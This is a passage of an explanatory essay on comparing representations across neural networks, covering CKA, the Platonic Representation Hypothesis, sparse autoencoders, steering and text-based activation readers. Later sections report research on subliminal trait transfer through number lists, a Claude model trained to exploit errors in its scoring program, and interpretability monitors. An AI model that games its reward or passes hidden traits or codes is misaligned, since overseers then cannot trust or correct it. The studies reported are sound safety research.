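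Rescaling a unit also leaves the output unchanged, but it changes the representational geometry. If we double the weights into P's first unit and halve its output weight, the pattern for (3, 1) becomes (4, 0) and the output is still 4. The pattern for (2, 2) is still (0, 0), but it used to be equally far from the other two patterns and is now twice as far from one as from the other. Two networks can therefore have different geometries even if they compute the same function.

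Rotation is more restricted because these units cannot go below zero. A quarter turn would send (0, 2) to (−2, 0), which would become (0, 0), and the network could no longer distinguish (1, 3) from (2, 2). A layer without this limit can rotate freely if the next layer's weights rotate with it. Large language models have something close to this in the residual stream, a running total of activity that each layer reads and adds to.

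In practice, the differences between networks may be smaller than these symmetries suggest. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that networks of the same design often reach similar weights from different starting points, once their units are reordered to match. This similarity makes it possible to merge separately trained networks and keep some of the abilities of each.

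### Comparing layers and joining networks

In the 1990s, Laakso and Cottrell compared distances in small colour networks. In 2015, Yixuan Li and colleagues studied larger networks in a paper called *Convergent Learning* and proposed ways to match individual units across them. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), later research showed that networks with different starting weights often develop features that do similar jobs.

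In 2019, Simon Kornblith and colleagues introduced what became a standard measure for comparing layers, centred kernel alignment (CKA). We present the same inputs to both networks and subtract each network's average pattern. For every pair of inputs, we then multiply the two patterns entry by entry and add up the results. If *K*ᵢⱼ is this product in one network and *L*ᵢⱼ the product in the other, the linear version of the measure is

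CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² × Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²)

This score is the cosine between the two tables of products. Rotating all of a network's patterns or enlarging them uniformly does not change the score. P and Q score 1. But for the inputs (3, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), P and its rescaled version score only 0.91 even though their outputs are always the same, so a score below 1 is not evidence that two networks do different things.

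Stitching, which feeds one network's activity into another's later layers, usually relies on a simple fitted layer *h* to translate the patterns. For an input *x* and networks *f* and *g*, the combined network is

*F*(*x*) = *g*_late(*h*(*f*_early(*x*)))

For animals A and B, *h* would be the quarter turn. Huh and colleagues describe how Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi used this method in 2015 to join a network trained to recognise objects to one trained to recognise places. Early layers were easier to exchange than late ones. Yamini Bansal and colleagues later found that networks trained without labels could closely match networks trained with them.

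Stitching has its own weakness because researchers usually train the connecting layer *h* to make the combined network perform well, so a flexible enough *h* may perform part of the task itself. Luca Moschella and colleagues avoided this by describing each text by its similarities to other texts instead of its raw activation pattern. This let them connect the first part of an English network to the last part of a French one without fitting a layer between them.

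### Models that know only one language

In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) studied language models that had each learned from text in only one language. The models in the main set shared a design but had different vocabularies, training texts and weights.

The team gave pairs of models translations of the same sentences. Across 36 pairs of languages, the CKA between the models' last layers averaged 0.78 on one set of sentences, compared with 0.17 when the sentences were shuffled so that none was paired with its translation. Related languages scored higher (0.82 for English and German, 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic), as did models trained on more text. Translations tend to have similar lengths and contain the same names and numbers, which may explain some of the difference between the matched and shuffled scores.

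Zhou and colleagues then fitted a rotation from one model's patterns to another's. More flexible maps reproduced the patterns more precisely but were worse at identifying which sentences were translations of each other. Finally, they recorded the English model's pattern as the model completed a factual sentence about a capital city, rotated the pattern, and inserted it into the German model as that model completed a different one. In most cases the German model switched to the English model's answer. The method worked in five target languages, almost as well as inserting a pattern from the target model itself.

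This experiment is the artificial counterpart of translating A's pattern and producing it in B. One of the team's measures counted any increase in the probability of the English model's answer as a success, which is easier than changing the answer. Even so, the experiment is much better evidence of shared content than a CKA score, because the German model's own readout used the translated pattern correctly. The team still needed translated sentences to find the rotation.

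### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues propose that networks with no training data in common develop similar representations because they are all converging on the same statistical model of reality. They call this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are shadows of the same reality, so a network that learns enough from either should come to represent that reality in a similar way.

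They first compared 78 vision models and found that those that could do more tasks were more alike. They then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each item *i*, they found the *k* items with the most similar patterns in each model, *N*ₖ(*i*) and *N*′ₖ(*i*), and calculated the average share of these neighbours that the two models had in common:

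(1/*n*) Σᵢ |*N*ₖ(*i*) ∩ *N*′ₖ(*i*)| / *k*

Huh and colleagues found that the better a language model was at predicting text, the more its nearest neighbours (the items it represents most similarly) overlapped with those in vision models. But the overlap score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference between the models.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect separately trained networks to develop similar representations. The more tasks a network learns, the fewer representations are good enough for all of them. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, which rules out many complicated ones that fit the data equally well.

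They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world made up of separate events. Suppose a network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs chosen at random. Under certain conditions, the best such network gives observations *a* and *b* the patterns *f*(*a*) and *f*(*b*), where

*f*(*a*) · *f*(*b*) = log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))] + constant

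For example, if two things occur together four times as often as they would by chance, the logarithm is log 4, or about 1.39. If every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, two pictures occur together as often as the corresponding sentences do. The distances between patterns will therefore be the same in a network trained on pictures as in one trained on sentences.

The weak point is the assumption that each event has one picture and one sentence. A caption leaves out most of what is in a picture, and no picture shows that someone believes in freedom of speech. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that models' representations can match only to the extent that their data share information. Consistent with this, they found that representations of more detailed captions matched those of the pictures more closely.

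*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves a similar result for networks that learn to predict the representation of one view of something from another view of it. If two kinds of data show the same world, and the training pairs connect the same states of that world, the networks' solutions are the same up to a rotation. With well-chosen pairs, such a network needed 21.6 million training samples to reach the alignment that next-word prediction reached with 900 million, so the choice of pairs can matter as much as the amount of data.

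Neither argument explains what the patterns are about, because the formula would give animals A and C the same geometry if C's sounds occurred together in the same way as A's odours. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly objects that the statistical measures behind the hypothesis cannot solve the disjunction problem.

### Translating embeddings without a dictionary

If the geometries of two networks are similar enough, translating between them should not require matched examples. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, tried this with text embeddings, the lists of numbers that some models produce to summarise a text. They took a million embeddings from each of two models, using different texts for each, and trained a network called vec2vec to translate between them through a common space.

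Since there were no correct translations to learn from, vec2vec was trained to meet three indirect requirements. Its translations had to be hard to distinguish from real embeddings for a second network trained to tell them apart. Translating an embedding into the other model's space and back had to return roughly the original. Translation also had to preserve the similarities between texts. In a test with one pair of models, dropping either of the last two requirements reduced accuracy from 91 per cent to zero.

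For models built on different base networks, the translated embedding was closer to the correct one than to any of 8,191 others in 82 to 100 per cent of cases. Gromov-Wasserstein matching, which paired colours and visual scenes in earlier experiments, got almost none right for these models, even though Jha and colleagues gave it the set of candidates. That method can therefore fail even when two geometries have enough in common to translate between them.

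The translations were less accurate on text that differed more from the training data, which came from Wikipedia and search-engine questions. On medical records, accuracy was between 1 and 60 per cent for models with different base networks. For translations to or from CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, it was between 0 and 72 per cent. The method also needed a lot of data. With 50,000 embeddings from one of the two models, accuracy was 81 per cent, but with 10,000 it was 1 per cent. Brain recordings rarely include responses to so many stimuli.

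This is strong evidence that separately trained text models share a detailed geometry, but weaker evidence that any good model of the world would share it, because these models mostly learned from similar kinds of human writing and their designers wanted them to put similar texts close together.

### How much of the agreement is real?

Part of the reported convergence comes from the way researchers measure it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two problems. First, unrelated patterns get higher CKA scores by chance when they have many dimensions and there are few inputs, so wider networks look more alike. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best score. That score tends to rise by chance with the number of comparisons, which is 144 for two 12-layer networks and 1,600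 for two 40-layer networks.

To correct for both, the team shuffled which picture went with which caption, searched again for the best pair of layers, and repeated this many times. If τ is the score that only 5 per cent of the shuffled comparisons exceed, an original score *s* becomes (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if *s* is below τ. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and a language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation between nearest-neighbour overlap and ability stayed at about 0.85. They conclude that networks are converging on which items are close to one another, but not on the distances, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

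Huh and colleagues' mathematical argument predicts more than that. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the argument implies distances should agree, and that the overlap between neighbours does not depend on how far away they are.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) finds that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. The researchers linked all the items in each network using the set of connections with the shortest total length. More capable models had more of these connections in common, even after the correction for chance. When the connections also had to be similar in length, the agreement was much weaker and rose less with capability.

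Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. Huh and colleagues used only 1,024 pictures, so the nearest neighbour of a car might just be the only other vehicle. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched for neighbours among many more items. For one vision model and one language model, the average overlap between the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. In the larger set, a car's nearest neighbour may be a car photographed from the same angle in the vision model, but a caption about the same make of car in the language model.

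Some decline is unsurprising, because finding the same ten items out of 15 million is a much harder test. But two models of the same kind, such as two vision models, continued to agree as the collection grew. The overlap between vision and language also held steady when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection. Koepke and colleagues conclude that models trained on pictures and models trained on text form the same broad categories but arrange items differently within them. They also found that, among recent language models, better ones no longer agree with vision models much more than weaker ones do.

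A high score may not result from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones. The random weights may preserve similarities among the inputs, as the random connections did in the simulated piriform cortices. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise argues that models alone are unlikely to explain alignment, since a set of patterns depends on the data as well as the model. This explanation is less likely to apply to comparisons between pictures and captions, because the inputs are so different.

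### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation of why networks and brains have similar representations. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, they propose that two systems' representations are similar to the extent that the systems developed under similar constraints, including their senses, goals, surroundings and energy supply. An *Umwelt* is the part of the world that matters to a particular organism, given what it can sense and do. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet markings on flowers but do not see red, and a larger brain would not give a bee human vision.

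The two hypotheses disagree most about the differences that remain between systems. If there is one best representation, we can treat departures from it as errors that will disappear as networks improve. If each system is adapted to its own Umwelt, some differences should be systematic and useful, and should persist. Bosch and colleagues mention that many vision networks rely on texture to recognise objects, whereas people rely more on shape, and that better-performing networks do not always resemble the brain more closely.

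They also suggest that existing comparisons cover too narrow a range of systems. People chose the subjects of the photographs that vision networks learn from, and named the categories. If a network trained on these photographs resembles a human brain, this may be because we have given it something like a human Umwelt, the world as humans perceive it. To test this, researchers could train networks on very different data, such as echoes or smells, and see whether the resemblance disappears.

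That would be a good test, since both sides can explain most of the existing results. Huh and colleagues accept that models with different information, or with one narrow task, may not converge. Bosch and colleagues list differences between networks with different random starting weights as systematic, but two such networks can have the same design, data and goal. Unless an Umwelt includes starting weights, their hypothesis does not explain why these networks differ.

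### Preferences hidden in numbers

Starting weights have a surprising effect in subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
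3. They train a second model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often responds that it is a cat. Cloud and colleagues found that this generally required the student and teacher to start from the same model or closely matched ones.

A simplified calculation shows why a common starting point helps. Suppose both models start with the weights θ, and that loving cats changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. The teacher's outputs on number lists then change by about *J*Δ, where *J* is the table of how much each output depends on each weight. A student that still has the weights θ and learns to copy those outputs changes its own weights in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The product of this direction with Δ is

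Δ · *J*ᵀ*J*Δ = ‖*J*Δ‖²

which cannot be negative. So learning to copy the teacher's numbers moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, or at least not away from them, and some of those weights may also affect what it says about cats. A student with different starting weights has a different table, so copying the same numbers need not move it in a similar direction.

Reordering the units would not prevent the transfer. If the student began as a copy of the model the teacher was trained from, with its hidden units in another order, as Q is a copy of P, every training step would be the same apart from that order, and the student would acquire the preference for cats just as well. So when transfer fails between two models, they must differ in more than the order of their units.

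Newer experiments show that a common starting point makes a large difference but is not essential. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used versions of a small language model, Pythia-160M, that differed in their initial weights, the order of their training data, or both. They counted the students that were more likely to name the teacher's favourite animal than any student in a control group. The last column gives the typical increase in these students' probability of naming that animal.

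| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Median increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

In a second family of models, OLMo, the median was 9.6 points for the same model and between 2.1 and 3.4 for different ones. Different models that shared starting weights had no advantage. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar contrast in larger models. A student based on Qwen named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers after learning from numbers produced by a Qwen model that favoured cats. A student based on Llama, another company's model, did so in only a few per cent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. Each setting had only one training run.

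Some of the signal lies in how often particular numbers occur. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that occurred as often as the first numbers in its answers. These still produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of from its numbers, students with the same origin as the teacher no longer had a consistent advantage. Those probabilities included ones for animal names, which may be easier for an unrelated model to use.

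The effect also depends on the prompt and the training method. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on lists from a teacher model that favoured wolves. In one setting, the student named wolves in about 50 per cent of its answers when the conversation began with the same standard instruction as in training. Without any instruction, it did so in only 13 per cent, compared with 9 per cent before training. The effect disappeared when they trained all the model's weights instead of a small added set. However, Tang and colleagues got transfer when training all the weights of Pythia, so this limit is not general.

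Subliminal learning suggests that part of a network's code is shared only among models that descend from the same starting weights and training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the effect to directions in a model's activity that push it towards a trait. Adding a model's own direction to its activity made it better at predicting numbers it had produced under the influence of that trait. The benefit was smaller when the numbers came from a different model, which suggests that each direction is partly specific to its model.

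Qwen and Llama can still share meanings even though a preference for cats affects their choice of numbers differently. Both can answer questions about cats, for example. The numbers probably don't mean "cat" even to another Qwen. On a theory like Shea's, they would need to help the model succeed at something by standing for cats, but here the preference is a side effect of learning to copy numbers. The relations among traits may be more similar across models than the numbers that carry them. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measured how training on data from a teacher with one trait affected each of 30 traits, and found that related traits formed similar clusters in different models.

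## Methods for reading the internal states of artificial networks

Two networks can have very similar geometries without anyone knowing what either network's patterns represent. Interpretability researchers try to find out, usually by studying one network at a time. They use readouts that turn an activity pattern into something a person can understand, such as a yes-or-no answer, a list of labelled features or a paragraph of English.

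### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from a network's activity. To build one that detects sentences about cats, researchers record the activity pattern **h** for many sentences, label each sentence themselves, and fit weights **w** and a constant *b* so that

probability of "cat" = 1/(1 + *e*^−(**w**·**h** + *b*))

is high for the cat sentences and low for the others. They then test the probe on new sentences. This is much like a neuroscientist's linear decoder, and it has the same weakness: a probe can show that information is present but not that the network uses it.

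Suppose we give network P a third hidden unit that adds P's two input numbers and has an output weight of zero. A probe could then read the sum perfectly, but P's output would still depend only on the difference between the numbers. Switching off the third unit would not change the output, which would show that P does not use the sum.

A probe's weights don't carry over to another network either. If a probe uses only the first hidden unit, the same output would mean that the first number is larger in P, but that the second number is larger in Q. We could easily train a new probe for Q, and the two probes would detect the same property from different patterns. But we would have chosen that property ourselves, and probing can't reveal a property that nobody thought to test for.

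### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for features without labeled data. A network may encode more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activity space, an arrangement called superposition. Single neurons are then hard to interpret because each contributes to many features. But if only a few features are active at a time, a second network, the sparse autoencoder, might separate them.

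Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, describe the usual design. An encoder turns the pattern **h** into a list of activations **z**, one for each item in a large dictionary, and a decoder adds up the items to rebuild the pattern:

**z** = σ(*W*_enc **h** + **b**_enc) and **ĥ** = *W*_dec **z** + **b**_dec

The function σ sets most activations to zero and allows none to be negative. Each column of *W*_dec is an item's direction. Training minimises

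‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + α *L*(**z**)

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty for using too much of the dictionary. In early versions, *L* was the sum of the activations. A common alternative, called TopK, keeps only the *k* largest activations and so needs no penalty.

A dictionary with only the items (1, 0) and (0, 1) has to combine both to reproduce animal A's pattern for odour 2, (0.8, 0.6), for a penalty of 1.4α. Adding (0.8, 0.6) as a third item reduces the penalty to α. Odour 2 is then a single feature instead of a mixture, although nothing in A has changed. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers have no principled way to choose between coarser and finer dictionaries.

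*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that reconstruction alone can't separate two features that always occur together. For example, if whiskers and fur always appeared together in a network's training data, reconstruction would not lead an autoencoder trained on that network to give them separate items.

The dictionary's items have no names, so researchers collect passages that strongly activate an item and ask a language model what they have in common. They then test whether the resulting description can be used to distinguish new passages that activate the item from passages that don't. This procedure takes an item's meaning to be whatever activates it, so the disjunction problem applies here too. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an item that researchers thought meant "God" might respond to any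 vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or even to text with no logical connection to God. The description alone doesn't show whether those responses are errors by the network or part of what the item means.

### One network, many dictionaries

If a network has one true set of features, two autoencoders trained on it should find the same set. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training autoencoders on the same language model and text, changing only the autoencoder's random seed.

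Paulo and Belrose matched the items in two dictionaries one-to-one, choosing the pairing with the highest average similarity. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder weights, and counted an item as shared if both gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the small language model Pythia-160M, two dictionaries of about 33,000 items shared 42 per cent of them. In the larger Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of about 131,000 items shared 30 per cent. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries on Pythia, about 35 per cent of a typical dictionary's items had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

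Many of the unshared items had convincing descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. The closest available match in the other dictionary responded to single characters inside longer words. A convincing description is therefore weak evidence that an item is one of the network's own units. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a stronger reason for caution, which is that autoencoders trained on language models with random weights can also produce items with plausible descriptions.

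Agreement rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries. Older autoencoders that penalised the sum of the activations agreed more than TopK ones. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activity, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

To see which items recur, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an older language model, and checked how often each item in one dictionary had a close match in the other 95. On average, an item had a match in about 75 per cent of them, but most items recurred either in nearly every dictionary or in almost none. The unstable items were active less often and tended to respond to superficial features such as capital letters or word fragments. The stable ones more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles or broader topics. Removing stable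 items damaged the reconstruction and the language model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

The unstable items lay in roughly the same region of activity space in each dictionary, so they were not just noise. To see how this can happen, suppose part of a network's activity is spread evenly around a circle. Three items pointing 120 degrees apart can rebuild any pattern on the circle, and turning all three by the same angle changes neither the average error nor the average penalty. Two training runs could therefore find sets of items turned up to 60 degrees from each other, where the cosine between the nearest items is only 0.5. By the usual threshold, the two runs would share no features even though both had found the same circle.

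*Position* (2025) argues that researchers should prioritise consistency between dictionaries. It proposes measuring the average similarity of matched items, and reports that TopK autoencoders can reach 0.80 on language models with suitable design choices. This score is not directly comparable with the figures of 30 and 42 per cent, because they measure different things. The average would be 0.80 even if two-thirds of the items matched with a similarity of 0.98 and the rest with only 0.44.

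Other researchers have tried to make the dictionaries more alike. Gerasimov and colleagues mention methods that tie items to examples in the data, train on text the model itself has produced, or require the first items in the list to account for most of the reconstruction. They also built new dictionaries from the items that recurred most often across separate runs. After brief further training, these reconstructed the activity about as well as ordinary dictionaries. This result is more informative than the new dictionaries' consistency, which follows almost by definition from picking recurrent items.

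It may also be possible to read a network without a dictionary. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses a claim by Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire that most neurons in large language models already have one central concept. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles", the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activity, have one main job. Mowshowitz considers this an important update but thinks the excitement went too far. If Cammarata is right, the neurons provide a natural set of vehicles within each network, and we no longer have to choose a seed to find them. But neuron 500 could still have different jobs in two networks, as it does in P and Q, whose units are perfectly clear but in different orders.

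### Dictionaries for several networks at once

Researchers can try to match the feature dictionaries learned by separately trained autoencoders, but an apparent match may come from how the autoencoders were trained. Paulo and Belrose describe another team's success in matching features between neighbouring layers of the model Gemma 2. All the autoencoders in the collection that team used had started from the same random seed, which may explain part of the success.

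A crosscoder, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024, avoids separate matching by learning one dictionary for two or more networks. Each item has a single activation but a separate direction in each network. For P and Q, it would calculate **z** from both networks' patterns for the same input and minimise

‖**h**_P − **ĥ**_P‖² + ‖**h**_Q − **ĥ**_Q‖² + α Σᵢ *z*ᵢ(‖**d**ᵢ^P‖ + ‖**d**ᵢ^Q‖)

where **d**ᵢ^P and **d**ᵢ^Q are item *i*'s directions in the two networks. One item would have the direction (1, 0) in P and (0, 1) in Q, and would be active when the first number is larger. It works like an entry in a bilingual dictionary, in which "dog" and "Hund" appear side by side.

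The penalty can make a feature that is weak in one network look as if it were missing there. Suppose an item with an activation of 1 really contributes an arrow of length *s* to Q's activity, and the crosscoder gives it an arrow of length *t* in the right direction. Q's part of the loss is (*s* − *t*)² + α*t*, which is smallest at *t* = *s* − α/2, or at zero if *s* is less than α/2. If the item's direction has a length near zero in Q, researchers may therefore wrongly conclude that the feature exists only in the other network.

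Harrish Thasarathan and colleagues proposed a stricter method, universal sparse autoencoders, in 2025. Each training step calculates the activations from one network's pattern alone, then uses them to rebuild the patterns of all the networks. An item found in P therefore has to predict something about Q.

Both methods can show that two networks respond to the same property, even if the networks encode it in different directions. But like alignment, both rely on researchers to pair the patterns, so they would also produce shared items for A's odours and C's sounds. Researchers must also label the items, and a label based on P's inputs would be wrong for Q if Q had been receiving something different.

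### Steering

Researchers can also study a feature by its effects. In steering, they add the feature's direction **d** to the network's activity while it is running,

**h** → **h** + *c***d**

where *c* sets the strength, and watch how the output changes. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, recall a well-known example from 2024, in which strengthening a language model's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made the model fixate on the bridge. This is the artificial counterpart of the experiments in which Choi and colleagues stimulated piriform neurons with light, except that the model needed no further training to respond.

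Steering, like use-based theories of content, treats a state's meaning as dependent on what later parts of the network do with it. It can therefore reveal when an item has a good label but no influence. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour. In the extended version of P, steering along the third unit by any amount would leave the output unchanged, because that unit's output weight is zero.

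An effect on the output can still be ambiguous. If adding a direction makes a model write "mouse", the direction might represent mice or just make that word more likely. The same question arose with the fly's giant fibre neurons.

The same direction may not work in another network. Adding (1, 0) to the hidden pattern raises the output by 2 in P but only by 1 in Q, because the first hidden unit has a different effect on the output in Q. We would first have to translate the direction, as Zhou and colleagues did when they moved an answer from an English model to a German one.

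### Translating activity into text

Some newer tools describe an activity pattern in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained such a tool for several of Anthropic's Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Like a sparse autoencoder, the tool has to rebuild the original pattern, but it does so from the written description instead of a list of activations.

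The tool consists of two language models that begin as copies of the model under study, the second with its later layers removed:

1. The verbaliser receives one activity pattern in place of a word and writes a description of it.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original pattern.

The verbaliser has never received a pattern as if it were a word, so without preparation it writes nonsense. The team therefore trained both models on summaries first. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 many unfinished texts and asked it to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" where each one stopped. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from the corresponding patterns, and the reconstructor learned to produce the patterns from the summaries.

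The main training then used reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A description *z* scored higher when the error ‖**h** − *R*(*z*)‖² was smaller, where *R*(*z*) is the reconstructor's pattern. The team reported that the share of the variation in the patterns that the tool could reproduce rose from about 0.3 to 0.4 after the preparation to 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of the main training.

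A description can get a good score without being true or even readable. The two models could in principle develop a private code that carries information in, say, the order of the sentences. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the words' ordinary meaning.

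The descriptions contained many false statements. For one text about Korean history, a description mentioned a chronicle that the text never named. Statements about general themes were more often right than statements about details, and a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred in descriptions of neighbouring words. Further training didn't reduce the rate of false statements. These checks cover only claims about the text, which anyone can read. Claims that the model is planning or suspects something are harder to check.

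One way to check these descriptions is to edit one and see whether the model's output changes to match. Given the first line of a rhyming couplet about a carrot, Claude Opus 4.6 normally ended the second line with "rabbit", and a description of its activity between the two lines already mentioned a rabbit. The team changed the rabbit to a mouse and adjusted related words to match. They then used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activity patterns and added the difference to the model's activity. The model then often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", but the edit worked only about half the time.

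In another test, the model's instructions hinted that even numbers would be rewarded, while the user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number. Editing the description to say that even numbers would be penalized made odd answers much more common. Since the edit contained no request for odd numbers, it probably changed how the model represented the situation, and not just the likelihood of a particular word.

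These results are better evidence for the reconstructor than for the verbaliser. They show that the reconstructor can turn a sentence into a pattern that has a fitting effect on the model. It might do so even if the verbaliser's original description was partly made up.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbaliser's descriptions could also include inferences that go beyond what the pattern encodes. They say that their request for summaries "deliberately leads the witness", because it asks one model to imagine the inner workings of another. A sparse autoencoder has less room to invent content, since it mostly multiplies and adds, but a person or a language model still has to interpret its items.

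This problem affects one of the tool's most impressive results. The team studied a version of Claude that researchers had trained to exploit errors in the program that scored its answers. Claude's training data included invented documents about an Oxford study of those errors. The tool's descriptions sometimes mentioned the study, although the tool had not been trained on the documents. Automated investigators also found the cause of the model's behaviour more often when they used the tool.

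The verbaliser started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights also contained knowledge of the study. The study's name might have come from the pattern, or the pattern might only have triggered the verbaliser to produce the name from its own weights. The difference hardly matters to an investigator looking for clues, but it could be tested by giving the same verbaliser patterns from a version of Claude that had never learned about the study. If the verbaliser still named the study when that model gave similar answers, the name would be coming from the verbaliser.

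Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand networks completely and towards safety work that could bring benefits within 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its activity into text is proving tractable. Tools that do this are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The need for them is growing because newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) described a similar move by Google DeepMind's interpretability team a year earlier.

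Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a translator also worked on closely related versions of the same model, although they did not study this carefully. Those versions have a common origin, so their patterns probably still have similar directions. A separately trained model would presumably need its own translator. Descriptions from the two translators would be easy to compare because they would be in the same language, but if both translators had learned from the same summaries, the descriptions might agree partly for that reason.

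### Several explanations for one behaviour

So far we have assumed that there is a correct account of what a network's states represent, even if our tools find it imperfectly. Network P casts doubt on this. One explanation of P is that it represents how far the first number exceeds the second, *h*₁, and how far the second exceeds the first, *h*₂. Another is that it represents the distance between the numbers, *h*₁ + *h*₂, and their signed difference, *h*₁ − *h*₂. Its output is then

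1.5(*h*₁ + *h*₂) + 0.5(*h*₁ − *h*₂) = 2*h*₁ + *h*₂

Both explanations are exactly right about every input, and they agree about every change we could make to the hidden pattern, because they describe the same pattern along different axes. We might prefer the first because P calculates *h*₁ and *h*₂ in separate units and only one of them is active at a time. A sparse autoencoder would also produce the first explanation. But in parts of a network where no unit has a threshold, such as a language model's residual stream, the axes have no such special status.

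In a 2025 paper, Maxime Méloux and colleagues tested small networks for which they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several parts of a network could each reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single part could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also match the same network, and a single algorithm could match different directions in the network's activity. The usual standards for a mechanistic explanation therefore did not narrow the candidates to one.

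McCoy and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in a method that otherwise worked very well. They trained networks to reverse lists of letters, then tried to replace each network's internal pattern with one built from a formula. The formula combines a vector for each letter, **f**ᵢ, with a vector for its position, **r**ᵢ:

*W*(Σᵢ **f**ᵢ ⊗ **r**ᵢ) + **b**

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, which gives a letter in first place a different code from the same letter in last place. The researchers fitted the vectors to a network, then fed the patterns produced by the formula into that network's later layers. This is a stricter test than a probe because the network itself must be able to use them.

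When the formula described each letter's position from both ends of the list, the networks still produced the right answer at least 99.98 per cent of the time in all ten training runs, each of which began with different random weights. Across four network designs and three tasks, average accuracy was above 99 per cent in all but one case, where it was 97.3 per cent. Separately trained networks therefore had the same kind of structure, although each needed its own fitted vectors. The structure also depended on the task. A formula that ignored order failed for these tasks but worked well for networks that had learned to sort letters alphabetically, because the result of sorting does not depend on the original order.

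However, a formula that counted positions only from the end of the list did nearly as well for the reversing networks. Positions from both ends include all the information in positions from one end, so the success of the richer formula doesn't show that a network uses both. McCoy and colleagues accept this. They aimed to show that networks have some structure of this general kind, not to identify the exact structure.

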